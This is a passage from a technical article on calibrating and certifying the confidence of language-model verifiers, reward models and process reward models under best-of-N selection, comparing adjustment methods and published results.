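| Qwen3-4B, probe | 0.87 | 1.52 | 2.6% | 0.0% |

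(The error columns use thresholds certified on single solutions. The coverage columns count a calibration without a certificate as zero coverage.)

When the thresholds were set on single solutions, selection pushed the error rate above the target in three of the four cases. Certifying the thresholds on selected solutions restored the guarantee, but in those three cases it reduced coverage to almost zero. The probe on Qwen3.5-4B was the exception because selection had cut its overall error rate to 12%, below the 16% target.

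These results agree with those of Zhuang and colleagues about the danger of using individual thresholds. They also show that a valid certificate doesn't make up for a scorer that chooses poorly. The evidence on coverage is more limited, since it comes from two small models with 74 and 122 calibration problems.

### When most calibrations produce no certificate

Even with the wrong thresholds, the measured error in the best-of-32 test exceeded the target in at most 5.6% of Balaji's repetitions, below the 10% that δ allows. Most repetitions produced no certificate, so they could not exceed the target. Balaji calls this "validity by abstention".

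Suppose 1,000 operators each draw their own calibration set and use a procedure with a δ of 10%. About 100 of them at most can expect to end up with a bad threshold. If 500 operators get a certificate, up to 20% of those certificates may be wrong. If only 100 get one, all of them may be. In general, if a procedure issues a certificate with probability P, then

P(an issued certificate is wrong) ≤ δ / P

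or 1, if δ / P is larger than 1. The formula gives the worst case, and the actual rate can be far lower.

Balaji simulated calibrations with known error rates to see how close real procedures come to the worst case. In one setting, the Bonferroni procedure issued a certificate in 56% of calibrations, and only 0.3% of those certificates were wrong. In another, with a weaker scorer and a stricter target, it issued one in just 0.5% of calibrations, and 52% of those were wrong. In a third, the figures were 0.4% and 69%. When certificates were wrong, the median true error rate was only 4–12% above the target in relative terms, so with a 10% target the true rate would typically be about 11%.

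An operator who has a certificate should therefore find out how often the procedure would have produced one. In the main GSM8K experiment, for a guarantee at three quarters of the overall error rate, the Bonferroni procedure produced a certificate in at most 10% of calibrations for 15 of the 21 combinations of model and scorer. Starting a fixed sequence at a suitable threshold reduced those 15 combinations to four.

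### A change of task

Balaji also applied thresholds certified on GSM8K to the same models' answers to questions about science, common sense and logic. The error rate exceeded the certified target in 40 of the 72 combinations of model, scorer and new task. All 40 were among the 45 combinations in which the new task's overall error rate was higher than the target.

The thresholds did very little to filter out errors on the new tasks. The median error rate among accepted answers was 94% of the rate for all answers. In the worst case, a threshold certified for 34% error was used on logic tasks, where 62% of the accepted answers were wrong, compared with 63% of all answers. Error rates stayed within the certified limits on easier tasks because those tasks produced few errors, but an operator can't count on new tasks being easy.

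### Planning the labels

The minimum of 59 accepted outputs is enough only if none is wrong. To have a good chance of a certificate, an operator needs an estimate of the true error rate among accepted outputs and of coverage. A small pilot can supply both. The number of labelled problems is then

accepted outputs needed / expected coverage

The table applies this to one threshold with α and δ at 5%, for at least an 80% chance of passing.

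| True error rate among accepted outputs | Accepted outputs needed | Labelled problems at 40% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 124 | 310 |
| 2.5% | 361 | about 900 |
| 4% | about 2,700 | about 6,800 |

A fixed sequence needs somewhat more labels, because every earlier threshold must pass too. The pilot problems can't also serve as calibration data if the operator used them to choose the thresholds. If a test fails, the operator can't keep adding labels and repeating it until it passes, because each repetition gives a bad threshold another chance to pass.

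Better ranking reduces the number of labels needed more than anything else the operator controls. Balaji ran simulations with a 16% overall error rate, a 12% target and a δ of 10%. With a scorer whose AUROC was 0.76, about 200 calibration problems were usually enough to certify a threshold, and with about 500 the threshold covered half of the outputs. With an AUROC of 0.66, coverage stayed below half even with 3,000 problems. For selected outputs, the AUROC that matters is measured among the winners, and it can be much lower than the AUROC among individual candidates.

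### Changes that void a certificate

Zhuang and colleagues list the number of candidates, the share of questions routed to another step, the generator and the type of task as changes that may require a new certificate. By the same reasoning, so may a change to any other detail of the selection rule that the audit records in its first step. An operator should also certify again after changing any of these:

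- the mix of difficulty in the questions
- the definition of a correct output
- the threshold itself, if the new value didn't pass the test, because even a stricter threshold can have a higher error rate
- what happens after acceptance, for example if users start to request several accepted outputs and keep the most confident one

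## How far adjusting confidence afterwards helps

A certificate limits the error rate among accepted outputs but doesn't correct the confidence reported for each one. If an audit finds that winners with 83% confidence are right 65% of the time, the obvious correction is to report 65%. A post-hoc adjustment is a function that makes this kind of correction by converting the system's original confidence into a new one. A developer fits it on labelled outputs after training.

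### Four standard methods

*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (Qiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines three common adjustments for a model that judges a solution by answering "yes" or "no". The model computes a number for each answer, and its confidence is σ(z), where z is the number for "yes" minus the number for "no" and σ is the function introduced with reward models.

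Temperature scaling divides z by one fitted number, T:

new confidence = σ(z / T)

The developer picks the temperature T that gives the lowest Brier score, or a similar loss, on the labelled outputs. With T = 2, a confidence of 90% becomes 75% and one of 60% becomes 55%. A temperature can move confidence towards 50% or away from it, but not across it, so it can't correct a verifier that reports 90% for answers that are right 30% of the time.

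Platt scaling can, because it fits two numbers:

new confidence = σ(a × z + b)

With a = 1 and b = −3, a confidence of 90% becomes 31%. The earlier formula for turning rewards into confidence is Platt scaling with the reward in place of z.

Isotonic regression assumes only that accuracy never falls as confidence rises. It fits the non-decreasing function of confidence that has the smallest squared error on the labelled outputs. Suppose six outputs, in order of rising confidence, are wrong, right, wrong, wrong, right and right. Accuracy drops after the second output, so the method pools the second, third and fourth and assigns each of them the group's accuracy of 33%. The first output gets 0% and the last two get 100%.

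Histogram binning groups outputs into bins by confidence and replaces each output's confidence with the observed accuracy of its bin. It makes no assumption about how accuracy changes from one bin to the next.

More flexible methods need more labels. With 200 labelled winners and a true accuracy near 80%, the standard error of overall accuracy is 2.8 points. Temperature scaling estimates its one number from all 200 outputs, so the adjusted confidence has a typical error of about that size. Platt scaling is about as precise in the middle of the range and less precise towards the ends. Histogram binning with ten equally filled bins has only 20 outputs in each, which gives a standard error of 8.9 points. It needs about 2,000 labelled winners to bring that down to 2.8. Isotonic regression is least reliable at the ends of the range, where it may assign 100% confidence based on two outputs, as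 in the example.

### Why the winner stays the same

Suppose candidate j has the highest score, so that s_j > s_i for every other candidate i. A strictly increasing function g turns a higher input into a higher output, so

g(s_j) > g(s_i)

and candidate j still wins. This is true for every question, so the accuracy of the selection rule stays the same whatever g is. The function also preserves the order of winners across questions, so, like the MedQA correction described earlier, it can't change the available trade-offs between coverage and errors.

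Those trade-offs can be poor even when the calibration error is small. Zhuang and colleagues tested their 4-billion-parameter model that reasons only when it is unsure. With a 5% error target, they could accept only 2% of its answers. The calibration error of these answers was 3.7 points, but the most confident direct answers included too many mistakes. Using only the confidence after reasoning to decide which answers to accept raised coverage to 23%, although that confidence had a larger calibration error of 8.1 points.

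The proof requires a strictly increasing function. Isotonic regression can create ties, and histogram binning can reverse the order of two candidates, so either may change the winner if the system chooses again by the new confidence. Reversing the order can help in the earlier example with a hidden mistake, where the flawed solutions score slightly higher than the correct ones. Isotonic regression can't represent a drop in accuracy at the top of the range, so it pools the flawed winners with correct ones. Histogram binning with a narrow enough top bin would give the flawed solutions a confidence of zero. If the system then chose by the new confidence, a correct solution would win almost every time at N = 32.

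The function must also act on the final score. Qiao and colleagues average the scores of a solution's steps, and adjusting each step before averaging can change which solution wins. Suppose one solution has step scores of 0.95 and 0.50, and another has 0.74 for both steps. The second wins by 0.74 to 0.725. If we apply temperature scaling with T = 2 to each step before averaging, the first wins by 0.66 to 0.63. Token-level temperature in a beam search acts even earlier, which is how it changed "Sydney" to "Canberra".

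### What the losing scores add

In the easy-and-hard example at N = 16, refitting on winners lowers the confidence assigned to a high score from 83% to 65%. The new figure is right on average, but it is the same for winners on easy questions, which are correct 95% of the time, and winners on hard questions, which are correct 35% of the time.

The other candidates' scores almost completely separate easy questions from hard ones. About 13 of the 16 candidates score high on an easy question, compared with about 3 on a hard one. If k candidates score high, the odds that the question is easy are 4^(2k − 16) to 1.

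| High-scoring candidates | Chance that the question is easy | Accuracy of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.4% | 35% |
| 7 | 6% | 39% |
| 8 | 50% | 65% |
| 9 | 94% | 91% |
| 10 | 99.6% | 95% |

Only 2.6% of questions have seven, eight or nine high-scoring candidates, so for nearly all the rest, k is enough to tell whether the question is easy. The table below compares three ways of reporting confidence for the same winners, 64.6% of which are correct.

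| Reported confidence | Confidence gap | Brier score | AUROC | Result of accepting at 80% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier's own | +17.4 points | 0.255 | 0.52 | 98.6% coverage, 34.6% error |
| Refitted on winners | 0 | 0.224 | 0.52 | Nothing accepted |
| Based on k | 0 | 0.137 | 0.84 | 49.7% coverage, 5.1% error |

Both adjustments remove the gap, but only the confidence based on k lets an operator accept half of the answers with few errors. The better ranking is consistent with the proof, because that confidence depends on more than the winner's own score.

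Zhuang and colleagues call an adjustment that uses such information policy-aware calibration. Their sufficient condition, which an earlier section gave in words, has a short proof. Let q be the reported confidence and let T be all the other information that determines whether the system returns a candidate. Suppose that

P(correct | q, T) = q

for every value of T. The returned outputs with confidence q are then a mixture of cases, and in each case the accuracy is q. The accuracy of the whole mixture must also be q, so selection does no harm. The verifier's 83% fails the condition because accuracy at that confidence ranges from 35% to 95% depending on k. The confidence based on k meets it.

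Real systems can only approximate T. For best-of-N, Zhuang and colleagues run the deployed rule on labelled problems and keep the returned outputs. They then fit a logistic regression that predicts correctness from the winner's confidence, the mean score of the candidates, N and log N, and apply isotonic regression to its predictions. In the easy-and-hard example, the mean score contains the same information as k. With real scores, the mean loses some detail, such as how close the second-best candidate's score was to the winner's.

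An auditor can check beforehand whether the losing candidates' scores are likely to help. Among winners in a narrow confidence band, the auditor measures how well the mean losing score ranks correct winners above wrong ones. In the example, this mean has an AUROC of 0.83 among winners with 83% confidence. A value near 0.5 would suggest little to gain but wouldn't prove it, because accuracy could rise and then fall as the mean score increases. Zhuang and colleagues use this kind of check for systems that send uncertain questions to a reasoning step. Across 36 combinations of model and dataset, its result had a strong rank correlation (−0.88) with the difference in accuracy between the two routes at the same confidence.

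### Results of policy-aware calibration

Zhuang and colleagues tested policy-aware calibration in 184 settings, covering best-of-N and several systems that route questions. Confidence gaps ranged from −11.7 to +20.5 points with conventional calibration on individual responses, and from −2.7 to +2.1 points with policy-aware calibration. For the routing systems, policy-aware calibration sorts questions by their initial confidence and fits a separate isotonic regression in each group. The table gives the results listed for each type of system, but doesn't include every extreme from the 184 settings.

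| System | What the test covered | Gap with conventional calibration | Gap with policy-aware calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | Five verifiers on unseen datasets, N from 2 to 32 | +0.8 to +14.6 | −1.2 to +0.3 |
| Reasoning only on uncertain questions | Nine models, 10–50% of questions sent to reasoning | Up to +16 on those questions | −1.5 to +2.1 |
| Passing uncertain questions to a larger model | Seven pairs of models, 30% of questions passed on | +2.3 to +8.4 on those questions | −0.6 to +0.5 |
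| Selection followed by reasoning | Ten settings | +2.1 to +7.3 at the largest N | −1.4 to +0.7 |

Zhuang and colleagues fitted the best-of-N adjustment at N = 1, 4 and 16, and it also worked at other values up to 32, which makes it useful in practice. An adjustment that ignores N would not work across different values of N. In the easy-and-hard example, winners with a high score are right 73% of the time at N = 4, so a function fitted there would still be 7 points too confident at N = 16.

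The figures are weaker evidence that the additional inputs help. Any adjustment fitted on winners from the same source will bring the mean gap close to zero, as plain refitting did in the example. The baseline in these tests was calibrated on individual responses, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of using the losing scores from the benefit of fitting on winners. The winners' Brier score and AUROC would show the difference.

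All four rows also report a developer's tests of its own method. Zhuang and colleagues independently checked one system, using the public records of a program that defers uncertain decisions to a reasoning model. Gaps on the deferred questions ranged from −10.7 to +18.1 points before adjustment and from −7.4 to +4.4 afterwards, a clear improvement but much less complete than in the four rows. Readers should look for an independent replication before relying on the smaller gaps.

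### Moving an adjustment to new questions

An adjustment fitted on one set of questions can fail on another for two reasons, and the easy-and-hard example shows both. First, suppose the share of hard questions rises from 50% to 80%. The function refitted on winners still assigns 65% confidence to a high score, but only 47% of those winners are now correct, so the overall gap is about +18 points. The confidence based on k has a gap of only 0.2 points, because k still identifies the hard questions.

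Now suppose the mix stays the same but the hard questions come from an unfamiliar field, where high-scoring answers are correct 20% of the time instead of 35%. Both adjustments are then overconfident by about 7 points on average. Knowing that a question is hard doesn't help here, because the adjustment for hard questions is still based on the 35% figure.

Zhuang and colleagues fitted policy-aware calibration on problems that resembled the verifiers' training data. When they applied it to unseen datasets, up to 6.1 points of overconfidence remained. The much smaller gaps in the best-of-N row must therefore come from adjustments fitted on other problems from those same datasets. An operator who has no labelled outputs from a new task should expect the remaining overconfidence to be closer to 6 points than to 0.3, and it could be larger.

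### Calibrating scores for reasoning steps

A process reward model scores a solution after each reasoning step. Developers often read the score as the chance that continuing from there will lead to a correct answer. That chance depends on which model writes the continuation. Qiao and colleagues therefore split the error in a score r into two parts:

r − q_2 = (r − q_1) + (q_1 − q_2)

Here q_1 is the success rate of the model that wrote the continuations in the training data, and q_2 is the success rate of the model in use. The second part is positive when the model in use is weaker, so even a perfectly trained process reward model will then be overconfident.

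In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) correct a reward model's scores for a particular generator. They had the generator solve 500 questions from the training set of MATH, a collection of competition problems. They cut its solutions off after each step, let it finish each partial solution several times, and recorded how often it reached the right answer. They then replaced the reward model's output layer with one that predicts the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of this success rate. The 10% quantile is a cautious estimate that the true rate should exceed nine times out of ten.

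The method, called quantile regression, trains the prediction r for quantile β against the observed success rate p with the loss

loss = β × max(0, p − r) + (1 − β) × max(0, r − p)

For the 10% quantile, an overestimate costs nine times as much as an underestimate of the same size, which pushes the prediction down.

The table shows the ECE, in points, of the median prediction for one process reward model and six generators. MATH500 resembles the fitting data. The AIME questions, from the 2024 and 2025 competitions, are much harder.

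| Generator | MATH500, before | MATH500, after | AIME, before | AIME, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 27.9 | 9.4 | 23.6 | 0.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.7 | 15.2 | 28.4 | 7.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 15.5 | 14.1 | 40.1 | 8.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 9.8 | 8.6 | 35.5 | 9.8 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 13.1 | 9.1 | 47.6 | 7.6 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 11.0 | 8.6 | 50.8 | 6.9 |

The large improvements on AIME are partly easy to achieve because Llama-3.2-1B solves only 0.4% of these questions in a single attempt. A model that always predicted failure would also have a tiny ECE. When Park and colleagues gave every confidence bin equal weight, the error rose for two generators on MATH500. These figures describe individual partial solutions, so they don't show whether the scores of selected solutions are calibrated.

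Park and colleagues compared their method, quantile regression, with temperature scaling, isotonic regression and histogram binning. The three standard methods often worked for weak generators, whose scores were too high nearly everywhere, but typically failed on AIME. These methods use only the score, and the same score can mean a good chance of success on a MATH question and almost none on an AIME question. Quantile regression uses the reward model's internal activations, which contain information about the question and the current step.

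### Using calibrated scores to decide how many samples to draw

Park and colleagues still picked the winner by the original scores. They used the calibrated ones to decide how many candidates to generate. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the number needed for a chance C of at least one success is

N = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p)

rounded up. For C = 99%, a success rate of 90% requires two attempts, 50% requires seven and 20% requires 21. Overconfidence is costly here. If the reward model predicts 90% when the true rate is 20%, the system stops after two attempts and has only a 36% chance that either is correct. The formula also assumes that the system can recognise a correct solution when it has one.

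When the system could draw up to 64 samples per question, the uncalibrated scores led it to draw barely more than one, so accuracy was about the same as without selection. With the calibrated 10% quantile, it drew 23% to 64% of the maximum on MATH500, and accuracy was 0.7 to 2.2 points lower than with 64 samples for every question.

On AIME the system saved few samples, since it drew at least 91% of the maximum. R1-Qwen-7B's accuracy fell from 26.7% to 18.0%, while Qwen-2.5-7B's rose from 11.7% to 18.9%. Chance could explain much of these changes, because with about 60 questions, each one is worth 1.7 percentage points. Llama-3.2-1B's result changed by one question even though it drew all 64 samples both times.

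*Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) addresses two weaknesses of quantile regression. A developer has to choose the quantiles before training, and the predictions can contradict each other, for instance when the predicted 60% quantile is lower than the 50% quantile. The paper's alternative, conditional optimal transport, learns to reshape the distribution of the reward model's scores into the distribution of success rates, given the model's internal activations. It preserves order, so a higher quantile can never get a lower value, and the developer can request any quantile after training.

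With the same process reward model and generators as in the table above, this method cut ECE on MATH500 by an average of 69.5%, compared with 47.1% for quantile regression. The MATH500 evaluation data included the questions used for fitting, which inflates both reductions. On AIME, where all the questions were new, the average reductions were 51.6% and 25.2%. Conditional optimal transport still left an ECE between 30 and 42 points for five of the six generators.

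The comparison doesn't show that conditional optimal transport is better than the method Park and colleagues used. Ma and colleagues built their own version of quantile regression, which left 42 to 55 points of ECE on AIME, while Park and colleagues reported less than 10. The uncalibrated scores also differ, with Llama-3.2-1B at 57.4 points on AIME in one paper and 23.6 in the other, so the evaluations must differ in some other way too.

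Ma and colleagues note that their method depends on how well the original reward model ranks solutions. With a different reward model, ReasonEval-7B, the method worsened the Brier score for Qwen-2.5-7B on MATH500 from 0.143 to 0.216. They still select the winner by the uncalibrated score, so any gain in accuracy comes from drawing more samples.

### Changing which candidate wins

An adjustment can improve the choice only if it reorders the candidates. Qiao and colleagues reorder them with BayesianPRM, a process reward model that makes 20 predictions for each step. A small network gives more weight to predictions with higher estimated reliability for that step. The system then shifts weight towards the lower predictions by multiplying each weight by e^(−r / 0.05), where r is the prediction. If two predictions of 0.6 and 0.8 start with equal weight, the final score is 0.604 instead of their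 average of 0.7.

In tests on four sets of questions with images, BayesianPRM had an average ECE of 18.6 points, compared with 25.7 for a standard process reward model. It raised the average accuracy of best-of-16 from 55.0% to 56.5%. With a different generator, accuracy rose from 52.2% to 53.1%, and majority voting did better than BayesianPRM on one of the four sets. BayesianPRM requires training the reward model, which takes more work than fitting an adjustment afterwards. Its ECE is still too large for an operator to use its scores directly as confidence.

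Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, change the choice without retraining the reward model. They subtract a penalty from the reward of unusual candidates:

adjusted score = reward − λ × prediction error

The prediction error comes from a second, smaller network trained to reproduce the reward model's internal activations on ordinary responses. Its predictions are accurate on responses like those in its training data but poor on unfamiliar ones, so a large error suggests that the reward model may be unreliable on that response as well. The parameter λ sets the weight of the penalty.

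Yu and colleagues generated up to 512 candidates per question with a small Llama model. They trained the second network only on responses to GSM8K questions and also tested it on MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

| Question set | Reward only | Penalty only | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
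| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 81.3%, 80.3% | 82.6%, 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 12.3%, 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 22.9%, 22.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the penalty prevented most of the loss from overoptimisation. Accuracy still fell by 1.5 points from its peak, although the paper describes it as rising steadily with N. On the other two sets, ignoring the reward worked best. The reward model was unreliable there, and combining it with the penalty only reduced the harm. An operator therefore needs labelled questions from the intended task to set λ.

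Some of the gain may come from penalizing solutions that don't follow the required answer format. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution first out of 1,000, and the combined score moved it to 996th. Yu and colleagues attribute the large penalty to the solution's formatting failure. A plain format check would also have caught it, so an auditor should include one in the comparison. The penalty is also small for a wrong solution that looks ordinary, and it may be large for a correct one that is original.

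Any method that changes the winner creates a new selection rule, which needs its own audit and a newly fitted confidence. The term "calibration" can obscure this. In CarBoN, a best-of-N method, "calibration" means changing how the model generates candidates, which changes the outputs.

### Matching the adjustment to the audit finding

| Audit finding | What to try | What it won't fix |
|---|---|---|
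| Winners are overconfident, but correct ones get higher confidence than wrong ones | Temperature or Platt scaling, fitted on winners | Accuracy, or the trade-off between errors and coverage |
| The confidence gap grows with N | Refitting at the deployed N, or policy-aware calibration with N as an input | A fall in accuracy at large N |
| Nearly all winners have the same confidence, but the losing scores predict which are correct | Policy-aware calibration with the mean candidate score | The choice of winner |
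| The gap differs between direct answers and those from a reasoning step | A separate adjustment for each route | Routes with too few labelled outputs |
| The highest-scoring winners are less accurate than those just below | Histogram binning and choosing again by the new confidence, or a different scorer | Mistakes that are missing from the labelled outputs |
| Many unanimous votes are wrong | Adding another signal, such as a verifier's score | Questions on which that signal is wrong too |
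| Accuracy falls as N grows | Fewer candidates, a better scorer or a penalty for unusual candidates | The reported confidence, which needs refitting |
| Few problems have any correct candidate | A better generator | Overconfidence, which needs a separate adjustment |
| Confidence is calibrated on the old task but not on the new one | Refitting on labelled winners from the new task | Later changes in the questions |
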